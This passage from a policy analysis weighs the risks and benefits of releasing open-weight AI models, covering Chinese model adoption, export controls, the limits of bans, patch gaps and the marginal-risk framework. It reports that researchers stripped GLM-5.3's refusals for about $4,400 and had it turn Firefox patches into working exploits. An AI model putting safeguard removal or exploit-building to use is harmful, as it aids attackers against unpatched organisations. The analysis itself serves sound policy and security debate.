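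- The risks are growing as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The following details come from the blog Bot Mutiny, which covers about the first 20 of the report's 50 pages. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public repository over the previous year. Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and this became public only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model. In the pages the blog covers, the committees don't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

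The chairmen compare this with the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They expect models to be even harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Anysphere's model illustrates how this can make a model hard to trace. But DoorDash's evidence suggests that models can be replaced much faster than radio equipment on thousands of towers. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a significant way. It said that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to different models almost immediately.

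The report also describes an attack in late September and early October, when someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more concrete than anything publicly linked to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. How much it counts against open weights depends on whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used a hosted service. Either way, a rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have protected the banks.

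*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the main recommendations. Congress should support an American open-weight programme, set a standard for recording where models come from, and require an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. It should also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process.

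These measures mostly concern espionage, dependence and hidden flaws in the models that companies run. They would do little about criminals who choose a Chinese model because it helps them. The proposed record of origins could help against misuse by letting investigators trace a derivative such as Calder-Ops, but only if the people who modified the model filled in the record honestly.

On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that the benefits, including lower costs, reach companies in every sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The committees agree that the models are cheap and useful, but they disagree with the industry about whether the savings are worth the national security risk. A company that saves money on its own chatbot doesn't bear most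 of that risk.

Two pending bills cover parts of this agenda. The No Adversarial AI Act, sponsored by Select Committee chair John Moolenaar, would extend the DeepSeek order to all AI models from countries that the law treats as foreign adversaries, but only on federal systems. A second bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. It advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Neither bill would stop anyone from publishing weights. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

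### China's draft export controls

While American politicians were debating how to keep Chinese models out, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

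Like the American regulations, the draft exempts technology that is already public, including through open-source releases. K3 and GLM-5.3 should therefore be exempt, but it is less clear whether new releases would be. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which implies that a developer might need some form of permission before first publishing a restricted model. If regulators read the final rules that way, China could review the world's strongest open-weight models before publication. The United States has no way to impose such a review.

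The draft hasn't visibly slowed releases. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. China also has commercial and diplomatic reasons to let its companies continue releasing weights, if the House committees are right that open weights are part of its strategy for winning foreign customers.

### What a ban would take once copies exist

MacCarthy argues that a safety review needs the power to ban models that fail it. He also thinks a ban could be enforced against models whose weights are already public, which many people doubt. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only "legitimate American companies and researchers".

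Suppose that the American government banned Calder-1 a month after its release. To enforce the ban, it would first have to define what it had banned. A computer can recognise an exact copy of a file from its digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. This check would miss both Calder-Ops and the anonymous user's version, so the government would need a reliable test of whether one model descends from another. Public records wouldn't be enough, because people often leave out a derivative's licence and ancestry.

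The government could then order download sites to remove the model. Hugging Face would probably comply, as it has staff and assets in America, but a site in another country might not. Private copies would remain too. Even Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take only about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second:

(1.56 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds.

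Enforcing a ban through cloud companies is more promising for the largest models, because few people can run them on their own hardware. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could refuse to offer a banned model as a service. They would have more trouble finding customers who rented bare machines and loaded the model themselves, because they would have to inspect private workloads. This approach fails for smaller models such as GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own hardware.

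MacCarthy answers that laws against guns and illegal images are worth having even though criminals break them. Driving a dangerous model underground would at least make it harder to find. In the Calder case, a ban might have closed the chat site if the site rented American servers, and the extortionist, who had little skill, might not have found another. But the system administrators in Lyon and their customers would have lost a useful tool first, because they were easy to identify and would have obeyed the ban.

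Guns are also an imperfect analogy, because seizing a gun removes it, while a seized disk may be one of thousands holding the same file. A ban after publication is therefore much less effective than a refusal beforehand, and the time for refusing can be short. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after it launched the hosted model, so a 30-day review that began at launch would have ended too late.

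MacCarthy concedes that copies and companies outside American jurisdiction are the real difficulty, and he proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He would also require both foreign and domestic models to pass a safety review before entering the American market. This would give Moonshot and Z.ai a reason to comply as long as they want American customers for their hosted services, but it would have less influence over a developer willing to give its weights away and forgo that income.

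## The arguments for and against open release

Few people want every model to be public or every model to stay private, so the argument is mainly about which models are too risky to publish. In *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), eighteen people from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed that open models were a lasting and mostly welcome part of the industry. They also agreed that a few models, especially future ones, might be too risky to publish.

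### The case for restricting release

The case for keeping a highly capable model's weights private has four premises:

1. Some capabilities can cause very great harm.
2. Publishing the weights gives those capabilities to everyone, for good.
3. The model's safeguards do not survive publication.
4. Defences come too late to prevent the harm.

A model adds to the danger of hacking only if it helps people do what they couldn't already do. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation. If so, the main danger is that many less skilled people, like the extortionist in the Calder case, gain the same ability.

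A biological attack could be far worse, but the evidence is thinner. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government testers now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI as a credible concern. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies from early 2024 that found language models gave would-be biological attackers no significantly better access to information than the internet did. Both studies tested much weaker models than today's.

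Open release gives nearly everyone access to a model, since people who can't run the largest models can rent access to them. The file remains available permanently, but its usefulness may not last. A model that finds flaws in the software of 2026 will be less dangerous once people have repaired those flaws. Biological risks don't decline in the same way. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a short online essay that otherwise favours open source, calls human bodies a "roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface".

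The claim that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models has the best evidence, since Anthropic's team removed GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising exception. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay on AI depend on attackers not having the weights.

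### How quickly defenders can repair software

Whether defences come too late depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Defenders who use the best closed models are in time if

time to find a flaw + time to write a repair + time for users to install it < the lead of closed models.

AISI estimated that closed models lead open-weight models by four to seven months in hacking. If defenders needed two months to find and fix a flaw, users would have two to five months to install the fix before an open-weight model could find the same flaw. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral about open weights, also relies on a lead of about six months to give people time to warn others about dangers and prepare for them.

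A repair can also show attackers where the flaw is. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes its code, so anyone can see a repair before the update reaches users. This delay is called the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from Mozilla's repairs. For about $1,000 of computing, it built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited.

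According to the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, the attack worked on all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, and GLM-5.3 took 12 to 48 hours each time. The attack also used one unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered on every run and Mozilla has since fixed. The researchers spent around $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 earlier fixes to Firefox, which is better maintained than most software, and found a median patch gap of 19 days. Companies' internal systems typically take many weeks or months to update. Mozilla has since moved to roughly weekly updates, but a week is still longer than two days. The premise that defences come too late therefore looks right for the many organisations that update slowly, but doubtful for a product like Chrome. Withholding weights also isn't the only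 remedy, since software makers could shorten the patch gap.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open release rely on a different set of premises:

1. Open weights spread power and competition.
2. They let outsiders inspect models and do safety research.
3. Defenders gain from them as well as attackers.
4. If one country restricts release, leadership moves elsewhere.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), an American civil liberties group, argued to the Commerce Department that if a handful of companies run all the capable models, those companies have the power to decide what knowledge and expression the models allow. CDT also compared open weights with open-source software. By one Harvard estimate, companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist.

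Open weights also protect users from being cut off. When a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, companies running open-weight models on their own machines could carry on. These companies benefit because released weights cannot be recalled, which is also why a dangerous release is so worrying.

Open release increases competition mostly among companies that build on models. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. Training Llama 2 would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and today's leading models are far larger, so people who download a model still depend on a rich organisation to make the next one. CDT concedes that Google used open-source software for phones and browsers to strengthen its own position.

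### What outsiders can learn from weights

With the weights, researchers can run a model without its developer's filters, alter its internal workings, and repeat an experiment on the same model years later. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier results hard to check. Their safeguards can also block legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a simulation of human behaviour that included toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

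But the weights leave out much of what an inspector would want to know. Researchers need the training data to trace a bias to its source, or to tell whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in that data. They also can't learn from the weights how people use a model or whether its developer enforces the terms. Bateman and colleagues add that nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary software, even with the weights and good documentation. An outsider could measure how often Calder-1 breaks into test networks, but couldn't work out everything it might do by reading its billions of weights.

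Many kinds of safety research need access to the weights. This is a weaker reason to give the weights to everybody, since a staged release could supply them to vetted researchers. But somebody would have to choose those researchers, and a developer might leave out its critics.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Saxe expects defenders to benefit more than attackers because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their own software before attackers see it. Defenders are also losing now, which gives them a strong reason to adopt new tools. He notes that AI has been able to help with scams and impersonation for several years without completely transforming crime.

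Andrew Ng makes a similar case in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, citing Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to defend itself in July as proof that open models increase safety. Price is another advantage. AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even a charity with almost no security budget could afford the lower price, but it is also affordable for criminals.

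*the dual use gap*, another online essay, asks who would receive the defensive benefits. Small organisations, local governments and the volunteers who maintain open-source software may lack the tools or expertise. An attacker can try one method on thousands of weak targets, while each defender has to fix their own system. The clinic in Ohio could have downloaded the same model as the extortionist, but it probably had no staff who could use it.

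Closed models can also provide much of the benefit. Saxe wants companies to offer their best closed models widely, with monitoring, so that defenders have better tools than attackers. Open weights would then matter most to defenders who can't afford closed models, can't send their data to another company, or keep having their requests refused. Those are substantial groups, but the benefit to defenders and the risk that come from publishing weights are each only part of the total from AI.

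### Whether restriction moves leadership elsewhere

Hedlin argues that if America abandoned open weights, the rest of the world would adopt Chinese models, which might be more dangerous. Closed American models couldn't replace the open ones, he argues, because many customers want cheap models they can adapt and run themselves. He also thinks America could negotiate safety standards with China more credibly if both countries had strong open models for the standards to cover.

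However, Chinese companies took the lead while American law left developers free to publish, so restriction didn't cause the loss. Hedlin's main remedy is for the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet its standards for performance and safety. If that worked, ordinary customers might use safer models, but criminals could still choose whichever model was most useful for crime.

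The claim that rivals will publish anyway is a strong argument for open release only when a model matches what is already available. Holding back a model that is well ahead of everything public would at least delay access to its capabilities.

### The marginal-risk framework

Most of these disputes depend on how much danger a release adds to what already exists. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for working this out, one kind of misuse at a time. The table shows their 2024 analysis of attackers who use AI to find software flaws, then how the answers look now.

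| Step | Answer in 2024 | What has changed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, and how | Hackers, from individuals to states, use models to search for flaws | Open-weight models can also turn flaws into working attacks |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools and need only one usable flaw | Closed models are much better at this, but their developers can monitor them |
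| 3. Describe existing defences | Several layers of security, defenders' own searches, and rewards for reporting flaws | Selected defenders also get early access to the best closed models |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models | A $1,000 attack on Firefox in a test, but little confirmed misuse |
| 5. Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk | Models help defenders to test code and notice attacks | They still do, but many organisations install repairs too slowly |
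| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them, and the balance with attackers doesn't change dramatically | Defenders' best tools are months ahead, but not everyone can use them, and the balance may be changing |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion was reasonable then, but it would be hard to defend for GLM-5.3 without new evidence about the last two steps.

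The framework can also weigh against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing software had existed for decades, but open models let people with no skill make such images of a particular person, sometimes on a phone. Such images already had victims, and good defences seemed hard to find.

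Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six incomplete. One of the six, a 2023 paper by Elizabeth Seger and co-authors, covered attacks on critical infrastructure among other dangers. On cybersecurity, it didn't establish how much risk existed without open models or how much those models added. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

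They acknowledge three limits of their framework. It doesn't provide a way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits or against the downsides of withholding the model. It covers only dangers that people have thought of. And it can help identify where developers and platforms need to cooperate, but it can't make them cooperate.

### A rising baseline and very large harms

One objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases can add up. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations complained that OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was "based on a moving target". The framework allows other baselines, so developers could reduce the problem by also using a fixed one.

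A second objection is that a small added chance of an enormous harm can still matter. Suppose that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people by one in 100,000. These numbers are invented. The expected loss is

0.00001 × 10,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.

Openly releasing a model might slightly raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million people. Records of past incidents could not reveal so small a change, so a quiet few years after a release are weak evidence about the worst dangers. But this objection to open release is easy to abuse. Nobody knows whether the added chance is one in 100,000 or one in ten million. At one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death a year, and the same release might save more lives than that through medical research. Someone who treats every tiny possibility of catastrophe as decisive would also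 have to oppose publishing biology textbooks. The objection is persuasive when there is specific evidence that a model removes an obstacle to mass killing, and a worst-case evaluation can look for that evidence.

### Who argues for what

Many of the best-known advocates of open release have money at stake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants more open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi thinks Nvidia's manifesto for open source "hits all the right notes". But he points out that the company benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips.

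Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells access to closed models. It warned in April that abilities like those of Claude Mythos would soon spread, with possibly severe consequences, and its researchers later criticised GLM-5.3's safeguards. Ng accuses the sellers of closed models of lobbying to "hamstring their open weight competitors".

Academics and civil society groups usually have less to gain, though they aren't all independent of the industry or of one another. People at Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which have built products or services around open models, helped write the marginal-risk paper. Two other co-authors worked at CDT, which then cited the paper in its own submission to the government, so CDT's support for the idea of marginal risk doesn't independently confirm it.

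The Columbia Convening, a 2024 meeting on openness in AI, helped spread the same idea. Its proceedings, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), summarise the six steps and recommend comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology. Mozilla, whose main product is open source, helped organise the meeting.

Seger initially took a cautious position on open release, but in 2024 she signed the statement by Bateman and colleagues. The signatories knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have. For riskier models they recommended "precautionary friction", such as a staged release. They called their judgement tentative and made it two years before GLM-5.3.

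In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists four motives for supporting open models: profit, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and a belief in freedom. He counts himself among those motivated by scientific progress. He also has a professional interest, since he builds open models and says that doing so set his career apart.

### Lambert's reconsideration

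Lambert gave that lecture on 22 October 2026, the day after the announcement of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports that OpenAI described them as among the most serious security problems in recent memory. An attacker could use them to take control of a computer running an unpatched site.

Researchers at the security firm Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, to find one of the flaws, and another firm, Wiz, had found both independently. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a coalition then spent two months on the problem, with PHP's maintainers leading the repairs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that news of the repair got out more than six hours early, and that several sites shut down while they waited for it. Mowshowitz also writes that Amazon reported attacks from 17 October,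 four days before the announcement, and that the Internet Archive went offline briefly, used Claude to write repairs for its older versions of PHP, and tested them with simulated attacks by models on its own machines.

One of the PHP bugs was 14 years old. Someone noticed it in 2024, but people didn't consider it significant. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to turn it into working attacks.

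This was awkward for Lambert, who had written on 6 October that predictions of unprecedented harm from open-weight models were on course to be wrong. He returned to the claim on 30 October. Some critics had told him that nobody serious ever predicted a disaster, so he looked up what people had said. He found two statements he still considers exaggerated, one of them from Anthropic, and a more reasonable one from Mowshowitz, who had expected chaos.

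He conceded that he should have given more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability, but he largely kept his position. He argued that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, and he took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that "the system" was working. He also admitted that he isn't a security expert.

He was right to check his own prediction, but the PHP flaws were a poor test of it. Defenders found them with a closed model, and the tools the early attackers used aren't publicly known. Earlier, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he called it "a total blessing" that open models took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed ones could do. AISI's July estimate for hacking suggests that much of that delay had already disappeared.

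In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast recorded between the two essays, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked what would change their minds. The later essay suggests one answer by distinguishing between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. That test is clear but demanding, since the Ohio clinic could turn patients away for nine days without coming close to meeting it.

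### What evidence could settle

Three of the disagreements are about facts, including how fast people repair software. Researchers have measured this for Firefox, and they could do the same for hospitals, water companies and local governments. If most of these organizations installed repairs within days, the case for restricting models that are good at hacking would be much weaker.

Another consideration is counterfactual access, meaning what an attacker would have used if a particular model had stayed private. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such abilities from criminals. That may be true of abilities already in public models, but not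 necessarily of those in the next model, which testers can compare with what criminals already have.

The third is how much misuse has happened. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, list many recent incidents, including the loss of $6.34 billion from Binance. But the list also includes a halt to flights after a router upgrade, and it can't show which incidents involved AI, let alone open weights. Investigators would need to identify the model and how the attacker ran it, which they rarely do in public. Even for the attack on South Korean banks, it is unclear how the attacker ran the model.

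### What evidence can't settle

Two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about release. One may be most afraid that a few companies and governments will control a technology everyone depends on, while the other may be more afraid of the harm that any of millions of anonymous users could do. Both dangers are hard to reverse, since nobody can recall published weights and a dominant company or government rarely gives up power willingly. Better measurements of hacking ability won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much of one danger to accept in order to reduce the other.

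They may also disagree about fairness. The firm in Lyon gains a cheap and useful tool from Calder-1, while patients in Ohio bear some of the risk without having chosen to. But keeping the model private would also disadvantage people who had no choice in the matter, including small organisations that could have used it to protect themselves.

Bateman and colleagues accept that release decisions are value judgements that depend on how much risk and uncertainty the decision-maker will tolerate. They ask decision-makers to be consistent, consider more than profit, and explain their reasons publicly. They observed that, as of 2024, a few companies had made most of these decisions, largely in private.
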